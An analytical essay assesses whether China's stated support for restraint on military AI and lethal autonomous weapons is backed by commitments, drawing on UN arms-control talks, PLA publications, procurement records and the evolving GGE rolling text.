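# China's positions on military AI and autonomous weapons as a test of restraint

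## What restraint would mean, and where China's position can be observed

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence in war to sort intelligence, advise commanders and guide weapons. Some of these weapons can find and attack a target with no further instruction from a person. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether such weapons need new rules, and China's diplomats have used those discussions to ask for restraint. In 2021 China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, told a UN conference that countries, "especially great powers", should hold back in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* contains a similar appeal, made at the UN General Assembly in October 2025. Meanwhile, China's armed forces,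 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing for "intelligentized" warfare, their term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons.

The 2025 statement contains no list of weapons that China itself would give up. Which limits on its own forces, then, would China accept?

### What a human controls

A drone might circle a set area for two hours, compare its camera images with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, and attack whatever matches. Armies can operate the same drone in three ways. An operator may have to approve each strike, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". The drone may instead fire by default while an operator watches and can call off the strike, which is called having a human "on the loop". Or the operator may choose the area and the profile, launch the drone, and have no further control.

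The launch-only drone is the clearest case of a lethal autonomous weapons system, or LAWS. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters article, describes a draft UN text covering systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. The supervised drone arguably fits that wording too, since it can strike without a human act.

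The value of human supervision depends on the operator's workload and radio link. An operator who watches one drone over open desert can probably stop a bad attack. With forty drones and a few seconds per target, the same operator has little practical ability to stop one. If an enemy jams the signal, a drone that needs approval cannot strike, while a supervised drone either turns back or carries on alone, depending on how its makers programmed it. Jamming and the need for speed are also much of the reason armies want autonomy.

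A government that promises "human control" has not yet said very much. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate praised human control and said states should choose its forms for themselves, according to the transcript in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's formula is closer to human supervision than to human approval of every strike.

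### The law and the forums

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already applies to all three ways of running the drone. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain they expect. These duties bind states and people, not machines, so whoever launches the drone and loses contact with it must make these judgements in advance, about vehicles and bystanders nobody has yet seen. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including China, must also review the legality of new weapons.

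States discuss anything beyond these duties mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members held informal meetings on LAWS from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Both the treaty's members and the GGE decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

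States do use the veto. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the treaty's annual meeting unless other states restricted observers' participation, and the whole meeting was held informally. More often, the threat of a veto leads states to cut provisions from a text. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted the final form of its "rolling text", the chair's evolving draft of elements for a possible agreement on LAWS. It describes such weapons and affirms that lawful use requires human control and judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes, and the text lost its references to design, development, predictability, reliability,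 explainability and traceability. The loss of design and development matters a good deal for restraint, because a state that accepts limits only on use can still build and stockpile the weapon. The text is not binding. The GGE sent it to the treaty's Review Conference, due in November 2026, and recommended that the conference endorse it.

China regards the CCW as the most appropriate forum for LAWS, and repeated this view in a working paper for the treaty's members (China, 2025). One good reason to prefer the CCW is that the big military powers belong to it, and a rule without them would achieve little. But the CCW also cannot adopt a rule unless China agrees. China's preference for this forum is therefore poor evidence of whether it wants an effective treaty or none at all.

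No government has a veto in the other forums. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, produce non-binding texts that each government can choose whether to endorse. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024), 61 countries endorsed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action and 30, including China, did not. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It is also non-binding, and other governments join by endorsing it.

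A refusal is easier to observe at a REAIM summit than in Geneva, because governments at the summit either endorse a text or visibly decline to. Geneva works by consensus, so a state that dislikes a text can negotiate its wording for years and then let it pass. Outsiders see only that the state did not object at the end.

### Who speaks for China

*Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) sets out a rule from Alice L. Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that the authority of a comment depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. This is a better guide than quoting whichever Chinese source reacts first, as foreign journalists often do. Speeches by top leaders and statements by ministry spokespeople rank high. So does an unsigned editorial in *People's Daily*, since the newspaper represents the Communist Party's Central Committee. An article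 under a scholar's own name does not carry that authority, even in a state newspaper.

By this rule, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs is the most authoritative regular source on arms control. The ministry says its arms control department drafts policy, consults other departments and organizes treaty negotiations. The ministry's statements in Geneva and New York are China's official position. A white paper carries slightly more weight because it comes from the government as a whole. The most recent on this subject is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office.

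The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and not to the Foreign Ministry. It is the army of the Party, not of the state. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) points out that Xi is the only person on both the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. A diplomat's promise about human control changes what a drone unit does only if Xi and the commission turn it into orders, which outsiders would probably not see. Many of the key documents are secret. When new rules for joint operations took effect in November 2020, officials announced them but did not publish the text.

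The Defence Ministry's spokesperson speaks with authority, and on military matters more directly than a diplomat can. But according to Wirth, operational command runs from Xi through a joint command centre to the regional theatre commands, not through the ministry. It seems safest to treat the spokesperson's statements as good evidence of what the military leadership wants foreigners to hear, and weaker evidence of what it tells its own officers.

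The PLA's newspapers and textbooks are easier places to find what the officers are told. According to a 2026 analysis of the archive of *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' principal newspaper, for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, daily readers had less reason than others to be surprised when two members of the Central Military Commission, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, came under investigation. Miller's rule still applies within *PLA Daily*, so an editorial carries more weight than an officer's signed essay on future war.

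The PLA's academies have a different sort of authority. Wirth describes a hierarchy with the Party leader's military theory at the top, then the Central Military Commission's strategy, then the operational concepts that research institutes develop, chiefly the Academy of Military Sciences. The best-known publication from these institutions is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers with several editions. Joel Wuthnow, who studies the PLA at the US National Defense University, examined the 2020 edition in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*. He calls such books teaching materials, not doctrine as such, but thinks their authors had probably seen classified guidance, including the military strategy itself. A team under a lieutenant general coordinated the chapters, so the book is more than a collection of personal opinions.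 It is evidence of what the PLA wants its commanders to think about, but not of what they are permitted to do.

Individual military scholars come last, though they write the most. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that PLA officers who theorize grandly about information warfare are often speaking only for themselves. The same caution applies to officers who write about AI, whether they predict battles too fast for humans or insist that humans must decide. Their work is still useful. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that lower-ranking Chinese media give a sense of "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". Likewise, if a PLA journal prints an argument for tight human control, one can infer that the argument is permitted, but not that anyone has adopted it.

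### How much a commitment costs

Restraint comes in degrees, and the simplest way to sort them is by what the state gives up. The drone shows the difference.

| Commitment | What it might look like for the drone | What the state gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating a principle | A diplomat declares that weapons must stay under human control | Almost nothing |
| Endorsing a non-binding text | The government puts its name to a declaration that operators should be able to stop the drone | Some reputation if it later does otherwise |
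| Accepting a binding rule against something it would otherwise build | The government joins a treaty that outlaws launch-only drones its army had planned to buy | The weapon |
| Accepting outside checks | Foreign inspectors examine the drone's software and test records | The weapon and some military secrecy |

A stated principle is weak evidence of restraint because a state with no intention of holding back would state it too. If one government plans to field drones that humans control only at launch, and another has decided never to, both can announce that humans must remain in control. The first will say that its officers exercise control when they choose the area and press the button. The announcements tell other states almost nothing about which government is which. I think they still have some value, because other states can quote the principle later, and a government that has repeated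 it for years may find it awkward to drop. But telling the two governments apart requires a commitment that the first would refuse to make.

A binding ban restrains China only if it covers weapons the PLA wants, so the effect of any rule depends on what the PLA is trying to build. Landmines and cluster munitions offer a precedent. China likes humanitarian agreements on them as a way to build ties with the global South, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, but does not want to renounce the weapons themselves while its main competitors keep them. Because this position is conditional, a fair test of China's restraint is what it would accept if the United States accepted the same. Binding promises may not last either. Le Poidevin notes that European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of Russian threats.

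Outside checks would be the most demanding form of restraint, and China is hardly unusual here. Mako criticizes Beijing for revealing very little about how it reviews new weapons, and says much the same of the other major powers. Compliance rests mainly on each state's assessment of itself. Autonomy makes inspection even harder, because a drone that waits for human approval before attacking can look identical to one that does not, and an engineer may be able to turn one into the other with a software update.

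When China declines a text, it may object to a limit in it, but it may also object to the forum, the states that drafted it, or a single clause. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada offers two explanations for China's refusal in Seoul: China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements that it thinks the West dominates, and some observers suspect that it wants to avoid constraints while it catches up with the United States. The refusal alone cannot show which is right. If Chinese diplomats support the same limit elsewhere, China probably objects to the venue or to the states behind the text. If they reject a limit at a Western-led summit and never propose it at the UN either, the procedural objection starts to look like an excuse.

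Conditional answers are the hardest to score. In its October 2025 statement, China supported a binding agreement on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". It wants states to agree first on what counts as LAWS and which of them to regulate. A government could mean this sincerely, but it could also use the condition to delay an agreement for decades. Observers can learn China's position from the phrase only when Chinese diplomats specify what would satisfy them, or when other states meet the conditions and China has to decide whether to accept an agreement.

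## What Chinese military writing and purchasing show

No official document shows whether the PLA means to buy launch-only drones, or how much it would give up under a treaty against them. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the PLA had released no guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Outsiders rely on what officers and military scholars write, what the PLA asks companies to build, and the few systems that state media have shown.

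### From a slogan to a textbook

Xi Jinping endorsed the idea in October 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". A 2019 government white paper also addressed it, and the 14th Five-Year Plan directed the armed forces to pursue it together with the two earlier stages, mechanization and informatization. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the textbook for senior officers, called intelligentization a "new military revolution", according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington.

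The language has hardened since then. In September 2025 *PLA Daily* published an article by the military writer Chai Shan that called the future of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized" (The Washington Times, 2026). The US Air Force institute that translated the article thought it reflected orthodox views, although it was a signed article rather than an editorial.

The meaning of "intelligentized warfare" is less settled. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the US research organization CNA, found that most Chinese writers never define it. In one of the few definitions they found, AI is used to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". In intelligentized warfare, AI takes over some of the jobs that computers help people do in informatized warfare, but Chinese writers disagree about which ones.

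### Speed, numbers and broken links

PLA writers expect AI to win battles mainly by saving time. Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to hitting it a "kill chain", and the thinking involved the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that completes the loop first can strike before the other reacts. Much of this vocabulary is American. CNA (2026) describes how Chinese analysts studied US efforts to shorten the path from sensor to weapon, then applied the same concepts to the PLA.

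In 2025, two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described how software could assign weapons to targets. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research institute RAND, translates the key passage. Commanders would issue a live list of targets, with no weapons assigned in advance. Software would estimate how well each available weapon could hit each target and how much damage it would do. The system would then hand out the tasks, much as a taxi app matches drivers with passengers, and close the kill chain "autonomously". The passage does not mention a person approving a strike, though the writers may have assumed that one would.

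Large numbers of weapons make human control harder, as speed does. Major General Zeng Haiqing has described cheap unmanned vehicles that divide up tasks among themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defences. An operator cannot meaningfully approve every strike in such an attack.

Several writers in Bresnick's sample worried that jamming would cut drones off from their ground stations, and that long-range data links hardly work underwater. Some concluded that the machines need more autonomy. Others wanted tougher networks, which would help keep a person in contact with the weapon, and Wang and colleagues found PLA engineers working on bandwidth, delay and resistance to interference. The technical literature therefore does not point only towards removing people from the control of weapons.

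Wang and colleagues also doubt that AI can speed up every step equally. They judged the systems of late 2025 well suited to spotting and classifying targets but too brittle for ambiguous decisions about whether to fire. A judgement like that can quickly become outdated. If a government relied on it, the technical limit on its weapons could disappear before a legal limit replaced it.

### Who keeps command

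Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 in Party, state and military outlets, about two thirds of them in *PLA Daily*. Most of the writers expected people to stay in charge. Some drew on Marxist and Maoist teaching, which holds that people, not weapons, decide wars. Others argued that machines calculate well but cannot match a commander's cunning. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people altogether, because combat would become too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

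The majority view is less restrictive than it sounds. These writers cared most about keeping people in command at the strategic level, and accepted limited human control at the tactical level, where a drone picks out a vehicle and fires. By their standard, an officer who decides to attack a beachhead and releases a swarm to do it is still in command, even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

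More recent evidence comes from Lim (2026), a professor of international relations in Tokyo, in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim searched for set phrases in more than 145,000 articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. Articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled over those years, so the increase is better read as a constant line held through a boom in enthusiasm for AI than as growing insistence. The usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

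But *PLA Daily* writers also describe commanders who delegate "bounded autonomy" to machines and keep the power to intervene. This kind of supervision fits Mako's view that China's diplomatic formula does not require human approval for every strike. Keyword counts cannot show how an officer would apply the principle to a particular drone.

The Defence Ministry took a similar position in March 2026, when it responded to a US dispute over military AI by speaking of "human primacy" in its use. "Primacy" is no more precise than "final authority" about when a person must act, and the PLA could honour either phrase while operating the supervised drone, or possibly the launch-only one.

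### How worried Chinese experts are

Officers who distrust AI might welcome limits on it, and on this point two of the main studies seem to conflict.

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The concerns in them included that nobody could explain or predict what the systems would do, and that people might lose control of them. Other concerns were attacks on civilians and friendly troops, and wars that start or escalate by accident. Some writers pointed out that no test programme could cover every situation an autonomous weapon would meet. China has fought no war in over four decades, so it also lacks combat data for training such weapons.

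Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, from 16 journals and military news coverage. They found little about escalation or AI escaping human control.

Differences between the samples probably explain much of this. Bresnick's search paired AI with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability" as well as "weapon", so it was likely to find people who write about escalation. Only 20 of the 59 articles came from authors with known PLA ties; most of the other authors worked in the defence industry or at civilian universities. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and sometimes had only the abstract. Engineers writing about missile guidance have little reason to discuss how crises escalate. The two studies therefore do not show that Chinese experts stopped worrying after 2022. Wang and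 colleagues add that the PLA may keep sensitive discussions in classified journals or leave them to civilian researchers.

The more practical fears appear in both samples. PLA researchers in the later sample wrote about AI systems that invent facts, enemies who feed false signals to Chinese sensors, and machine errors so unlike human ones that officers fail to notice them. A commander with these worries has good reason to test a weapon thoroughly and train its operators, but he may not want a treaty. Most of the writers Bresnick studied hoped to fix the faults and field the systems, because they saw AI as China's best chance of catching up with the United States. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that some earlier writers were open to international rules, but thought the restrictions those writers proposed were very limited.

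Nuclear weapons may be an exception. Some authors warned against using opaque algorithms in nuclear command or early warning, and in 2024 China and the United States committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Some of the concern is about American weapons. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Someone who holds that view could sincerely want limits on autonomous weapons, as long as the limits also applied to the United States.

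### What the PLA asks companies to build

Purchasing records are harder to dismiss as talk, since a military that asks for bids at least intends to spend money. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents, then read a large subset themselves. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system.

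Much of what the PLA wanted would help it find and track targets. It asked for software to recognize submarines from sonar data, follow ships, detect camouflaged targets and combine images from satellites and drones. The US military divides the kill chain into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. A ban on LAWS would allow nearly all of this work, because a person could still decide whether to fire.

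The CSET study leaves out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which Probasco and colleagues plan to study separately, so it is not evidence that the PLA isn't buying autonomous weapons. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, the same three researchers describe PLA experiments with drone swarms and AI for unmanned combat vehicles, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The CSET study does include a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

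In a few requests, the PLA sought AI to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and to help torpedoes home in. Such software might only guide a weapon to a ship that an officer has chosen, or it might let the weapon choose the ship. The requests do not specify which use the PLA has in mind. Probasco and colleagues also could not establish which projects produced anything that worked, or which products the PLA adopted.

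### What China has shown in public

Wang and colleagues describe a swarm test by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, which the state broadcaster CCTV reported in January 2026. One operator could control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up tasks such as observing several targets at once. Nobody can direct 200 drones one by one, so the machines must have handled much of the flying and coordination. The reported task was reconnaissance, and CCTV is not a neutral judge of Chinese technology. The test is decent evidence that the PLA's researchers can coordinate a swarm, but it is no evidence that the swarm could choose whom to attack.

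Footage from 2025 shows the GJ-11 drone operating with a J-20, a crewed fighter. The footage does not show whether this pairing would preserve human control. A pilot flying nearby may be able to approve a strike when a distant headquarters has lost contact, but one pilot could also release several drones and leave them to act on their own.

At the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. Official media presented some of these as belonging to new combat units, so the parade is better evidence of fielded equipment than a laboratory test would be. But spectators cannot tell from a parade how much autonomy a vehicle has.

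Wang and colleagues found many reports of units using AI to manage warehouses and train soldiers, but only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up the OODA loop or coordinates groups of weapons. Their survey of PLA publications ended in July 2025, before the parade and the swarm broadcast, but neither event shows that China has a weapon in service that selects and attacks targets without a person.

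### Whether the Party would trust a machine

Apart from ethics and law, the Communist Party's concern with political control is another reason to expect restraint. *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (Military Times, 2025) describes a report in which RAND researchers say the PLA exists first of all to keep the Party in power. Political commissars share command with regular officers at every level, even on submarines on patrol. Because the Party supervises its officers this closely, it might well refuse to let an algorithm decide when to fire.

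The best evidence for this argument is indirect. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes RAND's work on "mission command", a system in which senior officers set the aim and juniors decide how to achieve it. Some PLA researchers want it because headquarters cannot keep up with the volume of battlefield data. It conflicts with Beijing's strong preference for central political control, so RAND's researchers expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete. The PLA would decide faster if the Party fully embraced mission command, and decisions would stay slow if the Party kept central command. If only the top leaders believed in it, some units might exceed their authority in a crisis.

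Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues are writing about human officers, and the argument is weaker when applied to machines. The Party fears that an officer with discretion may prove disloyal or incompetent. A drone has no faction or ambitions, and it will carry out the same program whether or not a commissar supervises it. Central leaders could see autonomous weapons as a way to get speed without having to trust junior officers.

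Some evidence supports this reading. *The PLA and Mission Command*, a 2024 paper for the Association of the United States Army, describes a force whose personnel must increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decisions. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values AI decision aids partly because it doubts its officers' judgement. The PLA itself uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

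Five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have since been purged. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), the official explanations for removing Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli included that they had endangered the Party's absolute control of the army. Lim argues that both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI come from Xi's distrust of his own commanders.

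Lim's data also contain the best objection. *PLA Daily* has given almost no support to the idea that AI should replace commanders, and none of the 52 articles in the earlier CNA study proposed using AI to make up for poor officers. But when *PLA Daily* writers defend human command, they use the language of battlefield responsibility well over 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may take this reliability for granted. If fear of disloyal machines were holding the PLA back, its publications would probably show some sign of it, although censorship makes the absence hard to interpret.

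Lim also sees a practical obstacle, which is that frightened officers send false reports upward, and an AI adviser trained on those reports will repeat their errors. This could undermine the headquarters systems that Xi may want most. It would affect weapons that rely on cameras or sonar much less, so it offers little protection against autonomous drones.

*China's Command Revolution*, a dissertation on the PLA's command system, disputes the common expectation that a Party-controlled army will stay highly centralized and rather inflexible. If officers can have some initiative under Party control, machines may be allowed some too. The centre would set the area, the targets and the time limit, and the drone would operate on its own within those limits.

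The Party's interest in control therefore supports some limits better than others. Leaders who fear losing command of a crisis have strong reasons to reserve the decision to start an attack and to want weapons they can call back, but much less reason to insist that a lieutenant approve each strike. They should most want to avoid drones that nobody can stop, and being impossible to stop once started is one of the five features in China's definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban.

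## China's record at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

China's delegation made its boldest offer in April 2018, when it told the GGE that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. No other permanent member of the UN Security Council supported any ban. But the Chinese delegation made clear that its ban would cover only use, so the PLA could still have developed and stockpiled launch-only drones. The ban would have restricted the PLA only once a war had started, when the promise would be hardest to keep.

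A ban on use alone can still be worth having. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep them, and it helped to stigmatize their use. A ban on developing autonomy would also be hard to draft, because much of the software that lets a drone find vehicles for reconnaissance would also let it find them for attack. The weakness of a ban on use alone is that other states cannot tell whether a government meant to honor it until the weapons are already in use.

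### Five features, all required

China's position paper for the same 2018 session described LAWS by five features: lethality, full autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and uncontrolled evolution. Gerald Mako's essay for the Lieber Institute credits the list to a 2022 working paper, but the list dates from 2018. The 2022 paper used the five features to define only a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would ban, rather than LAWS as a whole. Other autonomous weapons were acceptable if they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. After this change, China could accept a broad definition of LAWS without accepting a broad ban.

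In December 2021, between the two papers, China issued a position paper on military AI that called on great powers to show restraint. Li Song, who presented it, also opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported, and wanted more oversight to limit the spread of military AI. The paper gave humanitarian reasons for regulation and also strategic ones, including trust between countries and the prevention of an arms race. The appeal suited China whether or not it was sincere, because a country that believes it is behind gains when everyone slows down.

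To judge the 2022 test, suppose an officer sends forty armed drones to search a valley for two hours. The drones divide the valley among themselves and attack whatever matches a stored profile of an armoured vehicle. Nobody approves the strikes, but an operator can call the whole swarm back.

| Feature | What it means | Does the swarm have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough force to kill | Yes, each drone has a warhead |
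| Full autonomy | No human can intervene during the mission | No, the operator can recall the drones |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No, for the same reason |
| Indiscriminate effect | The weapon kills regardless of target or circumstances | No, it attacks only what matches the profile |
| Uncontrolled evolution | The weapon learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, its software stays fixed during the flight |

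The swarm has only one of the five features, so China's ban would not cover it. The recall button alone removes two of the features, even if the operator never presses it.

If the maker leaves out the radio, nobody can intervene or stop the drones after launch, and the swarm has three of the features that define a banned weapon. This version also falls outside the ban, because it attacks by profile and does not learn. Even a swarm that kept mistaking buses for troop carriers might fall outside it, since it would be choosing targets badly, not killing regardless of target.

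Mako argues that because the test requires a weapon to have all five features at once, China has drawn "a remarkably narrow line" that leaves out many capabilities it is developing itself. Some of these weapons could still fail to tell civilians from soldiers. He adds that it is harder to establish who is responsible for an unlawful strike when a weapon is highly autonomous but a person remains loosely involved.

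He is right about the ban. It is hard to imagine a general wanting a weapon with all five features, since it could turn on his own troops and he could not switch it off. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth feature would make the weapon unlawful to use even without a new treaty. The ban would still allow everything the PLA is known to want, including the swarms and unmanned vehicles it has tested or paraded.

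The drone without a radio falls between the two classes in China's 2022 paper. It is not "unacceptable", but it does not meet the description of an acceptable weapon either, because nobody can suspend it. A binding rule that people must be able to stop every autonomous weapon would close this gap and place a real limit on an army that expects jamming. According to Mako, however, China asks only for "appropriate" human involvement in the weapons it would regulate. That word leaves open whether the power to stop a weapon would be a legal duty or only good practice.

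### Conditions for a treaty

China still supports a treaty, but with conditions. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), China called for a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and hoped for early consensus on "definition, characterization and scope". It also said that weapon systems using AI should remain under human control.

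In October 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the condition and called for military AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", but it dropped the sentence about human control. China's *Working paper* (2025), dated a month later, mentions neither human control nor a binding instrument on LAWS. Both documents are short and general, and Mako saw no change in China's underlying position through the 2025 sessions, so the omissions probably do not signal a retreat. They do suggest that Chinese diplomats do not think they must mention human control every time.

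There is a respectable case for agreeing on definitions first. Warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's approval, because the crew has only seconds to respond. A loosely worded ban might outlaw these guns, and any defence ministry would want to know whether it did before its government signed. China also asks for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns. If it gave up a weapon that a rival kept by interpreting the ban differently, China would be less safe and civilians might be no better protected. A narrow ban is also more likely to win over the states that own most of the weapons.

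Other states also want the basic two-tier structure that China proposes. In September 2025, 39 states called for immediate negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Mako. China differs from these states over which weapons to prohibit and when to start negotiating.

China's case is weaker on timing, because governments can settle definitions while they negotiate. They did so for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, even though its central definition was among the hardest things to agree on. China also has a veto in the CCW, so it can insist on waiting for agreement on scope while blocking that agreement.

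China's votes at the UN General Assembly are similarly noncommittal. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging states to complete the GGE's elements before the Review Conference. Mako reports that 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. China also abstained on the Assembly's first LAWS resolution in 2023. The 2025 resolution built on the GGE's own work, so a wish to keep the subject in the CCW does not fully explain the abstention. China may have disliked the pressure to move towards a treaty before it thought the conditions were mature. The two abstentions are weak evidence of a settled policy, since the committee also voted on LAWS in 2024 and 2026.

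### The text of September 2026

The GGE spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on its rolling text. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), addressed several of the dangers on China's list, but separately. It prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. States were also to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time, or that it could destroy or disable itself. The weapon was not to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. Commanders were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

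A weapon that failed on a single point would not meet that draft's standard, whereas China would ban only a weapon that failed on all of them. The draft was not especially strict, though, since most of these measures were things that states "should" do. The forty drones would comply if their officers set suitable limits, and even the version without a radio might comply if each drone had a self-destruct timer.

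The text became weaker in 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, noted that the July draft no longer restricted LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked.

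More text was cut in the last week, including the references to design and development. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations, which the delegate did not name, had demanded "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The quotation comes from a machine-made United Nations transcript, so the wording may be slightly off. Removing development suits China, which in 2018 wanted to ban only use, but this does not show that China asked for the change.

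#### A wider definition than China's

On 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood its working definition of LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not what its makers designed it to do. A weapon counts as a LAWS if officers give it a class of targets and it decides which members to attack, but it seems to fall outside the definition if they choose one particular formation themselves.

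On this reading, the forty drones are LAWS whether or not they have a recall button, because their officers supplied only a profile. A drone that can attack on its own appears to count even if its operator chooses to approve each strike. This partly addresses the problem that a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that attacks on its own and one that waits for approval.

China joined the consensus on this text. In 2018 its diplomats had defined LAWS as weapons that are unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve. Eight years later they accepted a working definition that requires none of these. This is a real shift, but it commits China to little, because the definition can still change and the text leaves open what kind of instrument might follow. The text also partly meets China's own condition, since states now have a working definition but no agreed scope for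 regulation.

#### Control and human judgement

States found it harder to agree on what people must do. After the March 2026 session WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported that some delegations still opposed concepts related to human control. The December draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by September delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". The new order may matter because "human" no longer plainly covers both nouns. A government could argue that a person must supply the judgement but that the control may be technical, such as a geographical limit in a drone's software.

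The following week, In den Bosch told delegates that the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. Turkey's delegate had already read it more narrowly, saying that Turkey would not treat the phrase as a new legal standard or as a demand for "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also held that the many sentences containing "must" only restated each state's existing duties, and that the text should not become the basis for a treaty.

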